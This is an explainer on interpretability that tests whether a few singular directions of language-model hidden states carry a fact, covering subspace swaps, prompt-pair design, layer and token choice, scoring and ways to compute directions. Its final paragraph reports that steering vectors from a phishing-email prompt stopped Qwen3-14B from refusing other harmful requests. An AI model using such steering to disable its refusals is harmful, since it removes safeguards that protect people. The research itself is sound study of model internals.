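# Low-rank subspaces in language models: testing whether a few singular directions carry a fact

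## What it means for a few directions to carry a fact

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A capable model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To do this, it must link a subject (the Eiffel Tower), a relation (is in) and an object (Paris), and this link is called a factual association. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, want to know what form the link takes as the model computes its answer. One common conjecture, the linear representation hypothesis, holds that networks encode features as linear subspaces of their internal vectors, so that a concept corresponds to a handful of the hundreds or thousands of available directions. This conjecture can be tested on facts. If a few directions carry "Paris", then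 changing the internal vector only along those directions should change the answer.

Saying that a few directions "carry" a fact can mean several things, and each needs a different experiment. Nobody appears to have run all these experiments on individual facts using the strongest directions of a model's own internal vectors. Much of the evidence therefore comes from related cases, such as behaviours and answer formats, or from directions that researchers computed from weights or gradients.

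### Hidden states and logits

At every layer the model holds one vector for each token of the prompt, the hidden state. GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, so a prompt of 19 tokens passes through 912 such vectors, by the count of Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*. In outline, each layer updates the vector by addition:

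$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

Here $a_l$ is the output of the layer's attention part, which moves information between tokens, and $m_l$ is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. The running sum is called the residual stream. Later layers take it as input and add to it, so a vector at layer 20 may contain material that layer 5 added.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by a large matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. In the running example, the logit difference is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports that GPT-2 Small averaged a logit difference of about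 3.5 on a task with two competing names. A difference of that size makes one name about 33 times as probable as the other. The logit difference also registers partial effects that a count of flipped answers would miss, since an intervention can halve the difference without changing the model's first choice.

The simplest intervention is a full-state swap. A researcher runs the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves one hidden state, then runs the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", with the saved vector in place of the target's own. If the model now answers "Paris", the vector at that layer and token matters for the answer. But the vector holds a lot besides the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the Colosseum prompt also indicates that the text is English and that it states a location. Swapping in a state from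 "Il Colosseo è dentro" would test the language, and swapping between "in the city of" and "in the country of" would test which attribute the model retrieves. A full-state swap moves all the differences between the two prompts, whereas a subspace swap moves only some of them.

### From singular directions to the subspace swap

To get candidate directions, run $N$ prompts, take the hidden state at one layer and one token position from each, and write them as the rows of a matrix $H$ with $N$ rows and $d$ columns. The singular value decomposition (SVD) factors this matrix as

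$$H = L\,\Sigma\,R^{\top}$$

The columns of $R$ are orthogonal unit vectors in the space of hidden states. These are the singular directions. The first is the direction along which the rows have the largest sum of squared projections, the second is the best one orthogonal to the first, and so on down; the singular values on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ give the ranking. (What comes out depends heavily on which states go in and on whether one first subtracts their mean.) Put the first $k$ directions side by side as the columns of a matrix $U$, and the projector onto the subspace they span is

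$$P = UU^{\top}$$

The number $k$ is the rank of the subspace. For a hidden state $h$, $Ph$ is the part inside the subspace and $h - Ph$ is the part in the complement, which contains all the directions orthogonal to the subspace.

Papers use different letters for the decomposition, which causes mistakes. Textbooks often write it as $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, in which case the directions wanted here are the columns of $V$. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) puts the basis vectors in the rows of $U$, so its projector is $U^{\top}U$. Papers also differ in what they use as the rows of the decomposed matrix. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) decomposes a matrix of hidden states, as above, and inserts only the top components into another model, though its subject is preference-tuned behaviour rather than facts.

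The subspace swap replaces the target's part inside the subspace with the source's and leaves the complement alone:

$$h' = h + P(h_{\text{source}} - h)$$

Suppose three prompts have two-dimensional hidden states: $(3, 1)$ for the Eiffel Tower, $(1, 3)$ for the Louvre and $(-2, -2)$ for the Colosseum. The SVD of the matrix with these rows gives singular values of about 4.9 and 2, and the first direction is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. With $k = 1$, the projector replaces both coordinates of a vector with their average. Suppose the later layers compute the logit difference, Paris minus Rome, as twice the state's first coordinate. The difference is then $+6$ for the Eiffel Tower (Paris), $+2$ for the Louvre (Paris) and $-4$ for the Colosseum (Rome).

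Now swap from the Eiffel Tower into the Colosseum. The difference between the two states is $(5, 3)$, its projection is $(4, 4)$, and the new state is

$$h' = (-2, -2) + (4, 4) = (2, 2)$$

The logit difference goes from $-4$ to $+4$, and the answer flips to Paris. Swapping the full state would have raised it to $+6$, so one direction accounts for 8 of the 10 points. The new state $(2, 2)$ matches none of the three prompts' states. Using the Louvre as the source would have produced the same vector, because both Paris landmarks have the same projection. In this toy example, the direction carries something like "Paris", and the difference between the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre lies in the complement.

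Subspaces in real models can be much larger than a few directions and still count as low-rank. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) needed 92 of 4,096 dimensions for a rule that the model infers from examples (which language to translate into), and it cautions that the translation itself may not be low-dimensional.

### Five claims in one phrase

When someone says that a concept "lives in" a subspace, they may mean any of these:

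1. Reading: a simple classifier can recover the answer from $Ph$.
2. Removal: without $Ph$, the model no longer gives the answer.
3. Insertion: swapping $Ph$ alone turns one answer into another.
4. Transfer: the same subspace does this in prompts unlike those it came from.
5. Storage: the weights of that layer hold the fact.

The experiments don't support assuming that success on one test in the list makes success on the next likely. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which studies directions that separate correct from incorrect answers, calls its removal, steering and swapping tests "not interchangeable". *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise tests removal, using $h \leftarrow (I - P)h$, separately from transplanting the subspace component and from moving it between contexts.

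A probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states) can read a fact from a direction whose removal leaves the model's answer unchanged. Jiang (2026) gives a simple example in *Refit the Probe*. Suppose the model writes a binary value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$. A probe reads $y$ perfectly from the first coordinate, but if the later layers read the second, deleting the first doesn't change the answer. Jiang found the same redundancy in small networks trained on formal tasks such as bracket counting. After he deleted the probe's direction, a newly trained probe recovered the old accuracy in every case he checked. In the two-coordinate example, if the later layers read the first coordinate instead, deleting it makes performance collapse even though the second still holds $y$. So even a successful removal shows only that the model depends on those directions, not that the information is gone.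 *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows the gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses in a language model's true-or-false judgements. Deleting features that aligned only with the probe moved the probe's readout more than deleting features that also influenced the output (a relative shift of 0.24 against 0.05), yet flipped the model's answers far less.

Suppose removal does work. Insertion may still fail, and Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with a logic gate. Say the model outputs "Paris" only if two components, A and B, both signal Paris. Knocking out A in the Eiffel prompt destroys the answer. Inserting A's Paris signal into the Colosseum prompt does nothing, because B still signals Rome. With an OR gate the results reverse: inserting either signal is enough, and removing one leaves the other to do the work. The toy above behaves in this second way. Removing the first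 direction from the Eiffel state leaves $(1, -1)$ and a logit difference of $+2$, which is still Paris, although inserting that same direction had flipped the Colosseum. (The Louvre fares worse: its score falls from $+2$ to $-2$.)

This pattern of working insertion and weak removal also appears in real models. The closest case to a factual association comes from a vision-language model. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-8B national flags and asked for the capital. They computed directions for each country from averaged gradients, not from an SVD of hidden states, and edited every layer of the language part. Restoring the country components in a run with a blank grey image recovered about 85% of the capitals. The components passed both tests in only 15% of cases, restoring the answer in the blank-image run and breaking it when removed from the normal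 run. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports a larger gap for sycophancy, which is a behaviour and not a fact. Eight directions scored 0.86 and 0.98 on insertion for two forms of sycophancy, while removal never scored above 0.07 on a scale where 1 means as much damage as wiping the whole layer.

Removal and activation tests can also agree. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports single neurons for particular people whose removal impairs recall about that person. It then replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated the matching neuron. The model answered 63.3% of the questions it could answer with the real name, against 1.8% with a wrong neuron. The 63.3% is somewhat inflated because the experiment tuned the activation strength for each person, and a neuron is not a singular direction. Still, the result shows that one component can pass both tests.

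Removal can also destroy information that insertion leaves intact. Both prompts in the running example call for a city, so a swap between them preserves that information, whereas removal may destroy "Paris" by destroying "a city comes next". The category and the specific answer do seem to be separable inside models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which a model may reply "Paris". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace by training on the effects of swaps, and found that negation mostly preserved the subspace for the answer category while changing the one for preference among candidates.

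### Portable and prompt-bound

The claims so far can all be true of a single pair of prompts. To test the transfer claim, a researcher needs to fix the subspace's directions, rank, layer, token position and scaling before running any test prompts. This frozen subspace is portable if it has the same specific effect in prompts unlike those it came from, and prompt-bound if the effect depends on the original wording, format or question.

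Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) give a clear case of the second kind in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*. Four models judged whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in some setting, and answered with the letter A, B or C. Adding a steering vector to the hidden state pushed the models toward the intended judgement by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale. The researchers then kept the vector but reassigned the letters. Under one reassignment, the push toward the old letter was still 3.00, while the push toward the intended meaning was $-0.33$, so the vector had mostly been promoting a letter. A low-rank part of the vector, isolated with an SVD of gradients, made up 15.4% of its squared length and kept 96.3% of the letter effect. These were social judgements, not facts, but someone who had tested only the original lettering could reasonably have concluded that this subspace represented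 "taboo".

The word "specific" in the definition also matters, because a change that transfers between questions may be mostly common to both. In *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded how the hidden states change when one entity replaces another in a factual question, then added the whole change, not a low-rank part of it, to a question about a different relation. In Llama-3.2-1B, this gave 49% less error than predicting no change. But for the part of the response specific to each relation, it did 11.4% worse than predicting no change. Most of what transferred was a shift that both questions shared. In the running example, a portable Paris subspace should move both "The Colosseum is in" and a reworded question about the Colosseum's location toward Paris, without making "Paris" a likelier answer to a question about who built it.

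Even if a swap transfers a fact perfectly, the layer where it is made may not store the fact. Suppose an MLP at layer 5 writes "Paris" into the residual stream and the next fifteen layers pass it along. A swap at layer 20 will then work in every wording tested, even though the weights of layer 20 contributed nothing. Stoehr and colleagues point out that an effective intervention at one place does not locate a behaviour there, because interventions elsewhere may work as well. Makelov and colleagues show that even an edit to the weights can succeed where the fact is not stored.

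In a full test, the researcher first chooses the prompts, the layer and the token position, computes candidate directions from one set of prompts, and fixes their number before looking at any test results. The researcher then removes, swaps and amplifies the directions, with controls, and checks that the swap did not work through a route the model does not normally use. If the effect survives, the researcher tests the same subspace, unchanged, on new wordings, formats and questions. The question of where the fact is stored is worth asking only after these tests.

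## Choosing the prompts, the layer and the token position

A subspace swap can move only what differs between the source prompt's state and the target prompt's state, because whatever the two share cancels in $h_{\text{source}} - h$, no matter which directions the subspace contains. As an idealisation, suppose the hidden state at the last token is a sum of three parts: $g$ for the language and format of the prompt, $c$ for the kind of answer that should come next, and $a$ for the answer itself. Then

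$$h_{\text{Eiffel}} = g + c_{\text{city}} + a_{\text{Paris}}, \qquad h_{\text{Colosseum}} = g + c_{\text{city}} + a_{\text{Rome}}$$

and the difference is $a_{\text{Paris}} - a_{\text{Rome}}$. A swap between these prompts can't reveal whether the subspace carries "a city comes next", even if $c_{\text{city}}$ lies entirely inside it. Real hidden states don't split this neatly, but the cancellation doesn't depend on the split. The choice of prompts therefore limits the conclusion before anyone computes a singular direction.

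### What each kind of pair isolates

The obvious pair changes only the subject, with "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the source and "The Colosseum is in" as the target. A successful swap changes the answer from Rome to Paris. Because the two landmarks are also in different countries, a direction that separates France from Italy could be mistaken for one that separates Paris from Rome. A second pair, the Louvre in Paris and Place Bellecour in Lyon, helps tell these apart. Both places are in France, so swapping a France-Italy direction should have no effect, while swapping a Paris direction should still change the answer. The Eiffel Tower and the Louvre make a useful control because both are in Paris, so swapping the answer part between them should change nothing.

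A researcher can't line up two subjects token by token if their names differ in length, for example if "Eiffel Tower" takes three tokens and "Colosseum" takes four. A swap at the last subject token then leaves the target's earlier tokens in place for later layers to use. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) avoids this by pairing each entity with another of the same type, token count and position in the prompt, such as Angela Merkel with Bill Gates in a question about mother tongue.

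It is harder to change the relation without also changing the answer category. For example, the source prompt could be "The Eiffel Tower opened in the year" and the target prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". If the swap changes the answer from "Paris" to "1889", the subspace may carry the date, or it may carry only the request for a year, with later layers retrieving 1889 from the subject's tokens, which the swap left unchanged. The result doesn't distinguish between these explanations because the relation and the answer category changed together. Using "The namesake of the Eiffel Tower was born in the city of" (Dijon) as the source prompt keeps the category fixed but requires two steps of recall.

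To isolate the category, a researcher has to change the scoring as well as the prompts. For example, the researcher could swap the subspace component of the activation from "The Mona Lisa was painted by" into "The Colosseum is in the city of". If the subspace carries the category, names of people in general should become more likely relative to names of cities. If only "Leonardo" becomes more likely, the swap has transferred a particular answer.

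The last kind of pair changes only the wording, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "Question: Where is the Eiffel Tower? Answer:". The correct answer to both is Paris, so when the model gets both right, a swap between them is a control that should not change the answer. When the model gets only one right, the pair is informative beyond its use as a control.

### Two subspaces from two sets of pairs

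The negation study by Yoon and colleagues shows how much the choice of prompt pairs matters. After answering a question correctly, the eight models in the evaluation repeated the same answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases. The researchers wanted to know what the word "not" does to a model's state, so they needed separate subspaces for the answer category and for the preference among answers within a category. They learned both with DAS at the last prompt token, using prompts without negation, in four models (Gemma 3-4B and 12B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B).

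Training for the preference among answers used pairs of prompts from the same category, such as the capital of Spain and the capital of France. It adjusted the subspace so that a swap from the France prompt into the Spain prompt made "Paris" more probable, where the model would otherwise answer "Madrid". Training for the category used pairs of prompts from different categories and rewarded swaps that made two reference answers from the source prompt's category more probable, whatever the source prompt's own answer was.

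Their main measure is a normalised gap shift. Let $s(a)$ be the log-probability of a complete answer. The gap is $s(\text{source's answer}) - s(\text{target's answer})$, and the shift is the change in this gap after the swap, divided by the distance between the target prompt's original gap and the source prompt's. A shift of 0% means the swap had no effect, and 100% means the gap now equals the source prompt's. The category test calculates the shift in the same way, using average scores for whole categories. All the subspaces in this comparison have rank 4, and the researchers fixed the layers before the final test.

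| Model | Among cities: layer | Learned subspace | Full state | Category: layer | Learned subspace | Full state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 23 | 29.9% | 35.0% | 19 | 80.1% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 38 | 32.2% | 69.8% | 27 | 74.3% | 108.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 13 | 13.5% | 13.5% | 15 | 141.6% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19 | 12.4% | 13.0% | 19 | 103.5% | 67.9% |

Random subspaces of the same rank moved the preference among cities by at most 0.1% and the category by less than 2% in either direction. The category figures are imprecise (the 95% interval for Llama runs from 58% to 280%), and the city figures come from only 64 prompt pairs, but the four directions clearly have a larger effect than random ones.

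When the researchers swapped the category subspace between two prompts of the same category, the preference between their answers moved by only 1.0% to 4.6%. So a subspace can have a large effect at the right token position in a factual question and carry almost nothing about which city is the answer. Someone who had tested only cross-category pairs would not have found this out. (Yoon and colleagues warn against dividing one percentage by the other to measure how well the two kinds of information separate, because the denominators differ.)

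With both subspaces fixed, they compared each question with its negated version. Within a category, adding "not" tended to push the preference subspace in a similar direction, toward the answer the model gave most often under negation, regardless of the original answer. Negation is therefore a poor way to build a prompt pair for a single fact. "The Eiffel Tower is not in" differs from "The Eiffel Tower is in" by a shift common to all negated questions, so a direction taken from that pair might represent "not" more than Paris.

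### Where the answer is during recall

A prompt of seven tokens in a model with 32 layers has 224 hidden states, and any of them could be the site of the swap. The usual way to narrow them down comes from causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran GPT-2 XL three times on each of 1,000 factual statements:

1. In the clean run, the model completed a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers saved every hidden state.
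2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average.
3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back one clean hidden state, and measured how much of the probability returned.

Restoring states had a strong effect at two sites. The late site, at the last token of the prompt in the last layers, was expected because the model is about to produce the answer there. The early site, at the last token of the subject's name, was a new finding. Restoring a single state there, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points. Restoring the MLP and attention outputs separately at that token had a peak effect of 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that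 attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, divided factual recall into stages, which Hochman and colleagues summarise. Early attention layers first gather the parts of the subject's name into its last token. MLPs then add the subject's attributes to that token, so the state at "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower" might encode Paris, iron and 1889. Finally, information from the relation's words moves to the last token of the prompt, which extracts the matching attribute from the subject's last token.

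Later work has mostly kept the two token positions but revised other findings. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models. GPT and Llama models showed the early MLP pattern at the last subject token, while Qwen models, and a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, showed larger effects from early attention. The attention finding is less certain, because cutting those attention layers out of the restored run hardly reduced the effect. The two results agreed only under a harsher intervention that blocked whole modules. This dispute matters little for a swap in the residual stream, since the stream contains the outputs of both attention and MLP modules. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same early and late sites in four masked diffusion models, which fill in masked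 tokens instead of writing from left to right.

Work by Hochman and colleagues suggests that several layers, rather than one, retrieve a fact. They took 2,000 prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly and 2,000 that Qwen3 8B did. For each prompt, they copied the subject's state at one layer into all higher layers and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, though for some facts it was layer 15 or even 20. Several layers, often not consecutive, had to process the subject before that point, and for about 80% of facts a second set of layers could produce the same result.

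In one test, they inserted the finished state into all the later layers at the subject's position and filled the earlier layers with states from the other entity. Llama then failed to give the answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. A likely reason is that tokens after the subject also attend to it at earlier layers, where they picked up information about the wrong entity. A single swap at the subject's last token can therefore fail even when the inserted state contains the answer.

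The token position also limits which prompt pairs are usable. In these left-to-right models, a token receives information only from tokens before it, so the state at "Tower" is identical in "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower opened in", and swapping it between the two has no effect. To study a change of relation at that token, the prompt has to put the relation first, as in "The location of the Eiffel Tower is". The relation's own words are also worth testing. In Gemma 3-12B, Yoon and colleagues found that negation had little direct effect on the last token, as replacing that path shifted the gap by only 1.3%. Replacing the path from "not" to words like "the capital of" in layers 8 to 11 shifted it by 15.1%.

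### A success and a failure on the same fact

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) is the best test so far of prompt pairs in which a model answers one wording correctly and fails on the other. Ruscio and Thompson asked each of eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 500 short factual questions and looked for those it got right in one format and wrong in another. Only the formatting and an instruction line varied (for example, "Question: … Answer:" against "Q: … A:"), so the subject, relation and answer stayed the same. They then copied the whole hidden state at the last token, three quarters of the way through the layers, from the successful version into the failing one and ran the remaining layers.

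This made the correct first token the top prediction in 55.6% to 88.9% of the failing versions, depending on the model. States from a successful version of a different question did so in 0% to 12.0%. When the test was repeated on five Qwen3 models, the rates were 66.7% to 90.0% with states from the same question and 0% to 23.3% with states from a different question. So by that depth, the last token's state in a successful version contains something specific to the question that the failing version lacks and that the rest of the network can use.

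The exact numbers may not be reliable. The search found only 18 to 45 such pairs per model in the main experiment, and it selected for facts that a change of format can upset. The different-question states came from questions with any relation and any kind of answer. A state from another question with the same relation would have been a harder control, because it would carry the information that a city comes next but not the correct city. Because the experiment moved the whole state, it doesn't show that a few directions would have been enough.

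Ruscio and Thompson's results offer some reassurance about the choice of layer. They inserted the successful state at the layer where the right token was easiest to decode, and compared this with inserting it at another layer chosen at random between 40% and 90% of the depth. The easiest-to-decode layer did better by 0 to 22 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant in any model after correction for multiple tests. With so few pairs, though, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

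### Run the full-state swap first

A subspace swap that does nothing has two possible explanations: the subspace lacks the answer, or the whole state at that layer and position has no influence on it. Only a full-state swap at the same site can separate them. It also supplies the denominator for a partial success. With $D$ for the logit difference, the share of the effect that the subspace accounts for is

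$$\frac{D_{\text{subspace}} - D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{full}} - D_{\text{target}}}$$

In the toy example, the ratio was 8 points out of 10, or 0.8. When the full swap hardly moves $D$, the denominator is close to zero, so the ratio is meaningless.

Two results from Qwen3.5-9B in the negation study show why a full-state swap is a useful reference. The learned four-direction subspaces shifted the gap by similar amounts, 12.4% for cities and 13.9% for people's names. Swapping the full state shifted it by 13.0% for cities at layer 19 and by 100.0% for names at layer 31. The city subspace therefore produced nearly all of the full-state effect at its site, while the name subspace produced about a seventh.

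The practical rule is to run full-state swaps across all layers and the main token positions on a set of exploratory prompts, choose a site where they work, and fix it before testing any subspace. The site with the largest effect may not be the best. After the last layer, the final token's state completely determines the logits, so a full swap there always transplants the answer, and a subspace swap would mostly recover the directions that the output matrix assigns to "Paris" and "Rome". Swapping at an earlier layer where the full swap still works leaves more of the model's computation to act on the change. Each model also needs its own choice of site. When Yoon and colleagues subtracted the average effect of "not" at layer 24, Gemma 3-12B returned to its original answer in 41.8% of cases, up from 4.6%, while the rate for Llama 3.1-8B barely changed (19.7% against 19.6%). In Llama, the subtraction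 had its largest effect at layer 13.

Swapping a subspace can have a larger effect than swapping the full state. For sports in Llama, swapping the learned subspace shifted the gap by 13.2%, while swapping the full state shifted it by 9.2%. Yoon and colleagues note that replacing more of the state can also alter other useful information. A subspace that beats the full swap may therefore be more precise, or it may work by a route the model doesn't normally use. We can't tell which from this comparison alone.

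A useful first step is to check that the saved states are the right ones. An earlier version of Ruscio and Thompson's study normalised the final state twice, because common software returns the last layer's state already normalised. The logits they rebuilt from that state had the same top token as the model's own logits in as few as 16% of cases, and Ruscio and Thompson later withdrew one of their conclusions. Checking that the saved state reproduces the model's own output takes a few minutes and would have exposed the error.

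### Scoring the answer

A logit difference compares two tokens, which is enough when each answer is one token, as "Paris" and "Rome" are in many vocabularies. Hochman and colleagues kept only prompts whose answer was a single token for this reason. With longer answers the first token can mislead. "New York" and "New Delhi" both start with "New", so their first-token logit difference is zero whatever the swap does. Yoon and colleagues instead score the complete answer, adding the log-probability of each token given the ones before it:

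$$s(a) = \sum_k \log P(a_k \mid \text{prompt}, a_1, \ldots, a_{k-1})$$

In another experiment, Ruscio and Thompson raised the final state's component along the right answer's output direction during generation, to the level typical of the model's successes. The model then produced the right first token in 83% to 93% of the cases it had originally failed, but the full right answer in only 31% to 38%. Their transfer results between wordings also count first tokens, so these results probably overstate how often the model would have given the full right answer.

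The answer must also start at the first token of the response. When the prompt had no examples, the models without instruction tuning often began with a narrating word. Ruscio and Thompson put three worked examples before each question and required that at least 70% of a model's correct responses start with an accepted answer token. All their models easily met this threshold.

Counting flipped answers would class a swap that ends at a logit difference of $-0.1$ as a failure and one that ends at $+0.1$ as a success, although the two had almost the same effect. The logit difference itself avoids this problem but doesn't show which answer's score changed. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the changes that negation causes in 256 selected neurons of Gemma 3-12B, the alternative answer's score rose by 7.20 (in natural-log units) relative to the original's, but both scores had fallen, the original's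 by 8.26 and the alternative's by 1.06. A swap that seems to insert Paris might likewise only suppress Rome, so the two scores need to be reported separately.

A third answer can also win. If a swap lifts "Paris" above "Rome" but lifts "Milan" above both, the Paris–Rome difference looks like a success. Ruscio and Thompson guard against this by subtracting the score of the strongest competitor, whichever word that is:

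$$M = z_{\text{Paris}} - \max_{v \neq \text{Paris}} z_v$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the maximum is over tokens that contain a letter or a digit. The answers the model gives are also worth counting. In Qwen3.5-9B, subtracting the average effect of "not" brought back the original answer in 11.6% of cases, up from 1.1%, while the average gap changed by 0.5%, which was not statistically significant.

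## Finding candidate directions

An SVD ranks directions by how much of the decomposed matrix they account for. The calculation doesn't use the answer to the factual question, so the top-ranked direction may have no effect on that answer.

In a toy example with four prompts, two are about the Eiffel Tower and two are about the Colosseum. Each landmark appears once in a question and once in a statement to complete, and each hidden state has two coordinates. The mean-centered Eiffel states are $(10, 1)$ for the question and $(-10, 1)$ for the statement, and the Colosseum states are $(10, -1)$ for the question and $(-10, -1)$ for the statement. The later layers compute the logit difference, Paris minus Rome, as 3 times the second coordinate, which gives $+3$ for the Eiffel Tower and $-3$ for the Colosseum.

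The squares of the first coordinates sum to 400 and those of the second to 4, so the singular values are 20 and 2. The first singular direction, $(1, 0)$, accounts for 99.0% of the variance, and swapping it changes the format but not the logit difference. The second, $(0, 1)$, accounts for only 1.0% of the variance but for the entire effect on the answer. A researcher who kept only the first direction because it explains 99% of the variance would wrongly conclude that no low-rank subspace at this site carries the answer.

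Subtracting the Colosseum state from the Eiffel state within each format removes the effect of format before the SVD is run. For the questions, $(10, 1) - (10, -1) = (0, 2)$, and the statements give the same result. An SVD of these two differences returns $(0, 1)$ as its first direction, and the second singular value is zero.

### Six matrices to decompose

Researchers have tried several matrices besides the hidden states. In the table below, $D$ is the logit difference, $\mu$ is the mean state, and each matrix row comes from one prompt or one pair of prompts unless otherwise noted.

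| What to decompose | Matrix | Cost of building it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw states | rows $h_i$ | one forward pass per prompt |
| Centred states | rows $h_i - \mu$ | one forward pass per prompt |
| Paired differences | rows $h_i^{\text{source}} - h_i^{\text{target}}$ | two forward passes per pair |
| Weights | the trained matrix of an attention head or MLP | no prompts |
| Gradients | rows $\nabla_h D(h_i)$ | a forward and a backward pass per prompt |
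| Jacobian | $J = \partial h_{\text{later}} / \partial h_{\text{earlier}}$, for one prompt | repeated passes per pair of layers |

The compute needed for the SVD of a matrix with $N$ rows and $d$ columns grows with the smaller of $N^2d$ and $Nd^2$. With 200 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, the SVD takes far less compute than one forward pass through a model with billions of parameters. The number of directions can't exceed the number of prompts, so 20 prompts yield at most 20 directions, or 19 after centring.

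**Raw states.** If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the states, then

$$\tfrac{1}{N} H^{\top}H = C + \mu\mu^{\top}$$

A large mean therefore dominates the first direction. If the four states above had a mean of $(30, 40)$, the first direction would point within about one degree of that mean and account for 97.6% of the sum of squares. That direction would mix format and city in proportions that depend mainly on the mean, which all four prompts share.

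**Centred states.** Subtracting the mean first turns the SVD into principal component analysis (PCA), so the directions describe how the prompts differ. Their order depends on the prompt set. With only the two questions in the example, the format coordinate would be constant and the answer direction would come first.

Individual directions are also unreliable when their singular values are close. If the format coordinate in the example were $\pm 1$ instead of $\pm 10$, both singular values would be 2, and any two orthogonal directions would give a correct decomposition. In real data, adding or removing a few prompts can rotate such directions into each other, but the subspace they span is more stable than either direction.

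**Paired differences.** The simplest summary is the average difference,

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(h_i^{\text{source}} - h_i^{\text{target}}\right)$$

which is the construction that Gao and colleagues used for their steering vectors. It gives one direction, and it cancels out if half the pairs run from Rome to Paris and half from Paris to Rome. An SVD can return several directions and is indifferent to the sign of a row. It shouldn't be centred, though. Both differences in the example are $(0, 2)$, so subtracting their mean leaves a matrix of zeros and deletes the very direction the researcher wants.

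Swaps can also succeed trivially when the directions come from paired differences. With a single pair, the only direction is the difference itself, so swapping along it reproduces the full-state swap exactly, whatever the difference contains. If the subspace keeps all the directions from $N$ pairs, the same is true of every pair in the set. Testing whether the subspace carries anything specific therefore requires pairs that were not used to build it.

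**Weights.** An attention head takes a weighted average of states, $\nu$, and multiplies it by its combined value and output matrix. The SVD splits that matrix into terms $\sigma_k\, l_k r_k^{\top}$, so the head's output is

$$y = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(\nu \cdot l_k)\, r_k$$

Each term of the singular value decomposition reads the input along one direction, $l_k$, and writes to the residual stream along another, $r_k$. The singular value $\sigma_k$ is the gain between them. An MLP has two such matrices with a nonlinear function in between, so the researcher has to decompose them separately. The resulting directions and gains apply to every prompt, but a high gain matters only if the inputs differ along $l_k$.

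**Gradients.** The gradient of $D$ at a hidden state gives the direction in which a small push raises the logit difference fastest. Stacking the gradients from many prompts and taking an SVD gives the directions to which the answer is most sensitive. In the example, every gradient is $(0, 3)$, so a single prompt would find the right direction. In a real model, a gradient is accurate only near the state where it is computed, and a swap can move the state far from there. Gradients also capture sensitivity to any push, including pushes unlike anything that happens on normal inputs and, as in the gradient subspace of Gao and colleagues, pushes toward an answer letter.

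**The Jacobian.** This matrix describes how a small change at one layer alters the state at a later layer. Its right singular vectors are the unit-length changes at the earlier layer with the largest effects at the later one. With 4,096 coordinates the matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but power iteration finds the top directions without building it:

1. Start with a random unit vector $v$.
2. Use automatic differentiation to compute $Jv$, then $J^{\top}(Jv)$.
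3. Rescale the result to unit length and repeat.

Each round multiplies the part of $v$ along the $k$-th singular direction by $\sigma_k^2$, so the direction with the largest singular value soon dominates. Running several vectors together and making them orthogonal after each round also gives the next directions.

Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, recovered the top directions in roughly 15 forward passes per pair of layers. They added these vectors to the states of Qwen3-14B and tested them on seven of Anthropic's evaluations of risky AI behaviour. The vectors steered the model more strongly than average paired differences did, and transferred better from one evaluation to another. MELBO, a nonlinear method that has the same aim but needs more compute, gave similar results when they scored logits and slightly better results when they scored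 the model's written output. Vectors from a single prompt asking for a phishing email also stopped the model from refusing some other categories of harmful request.

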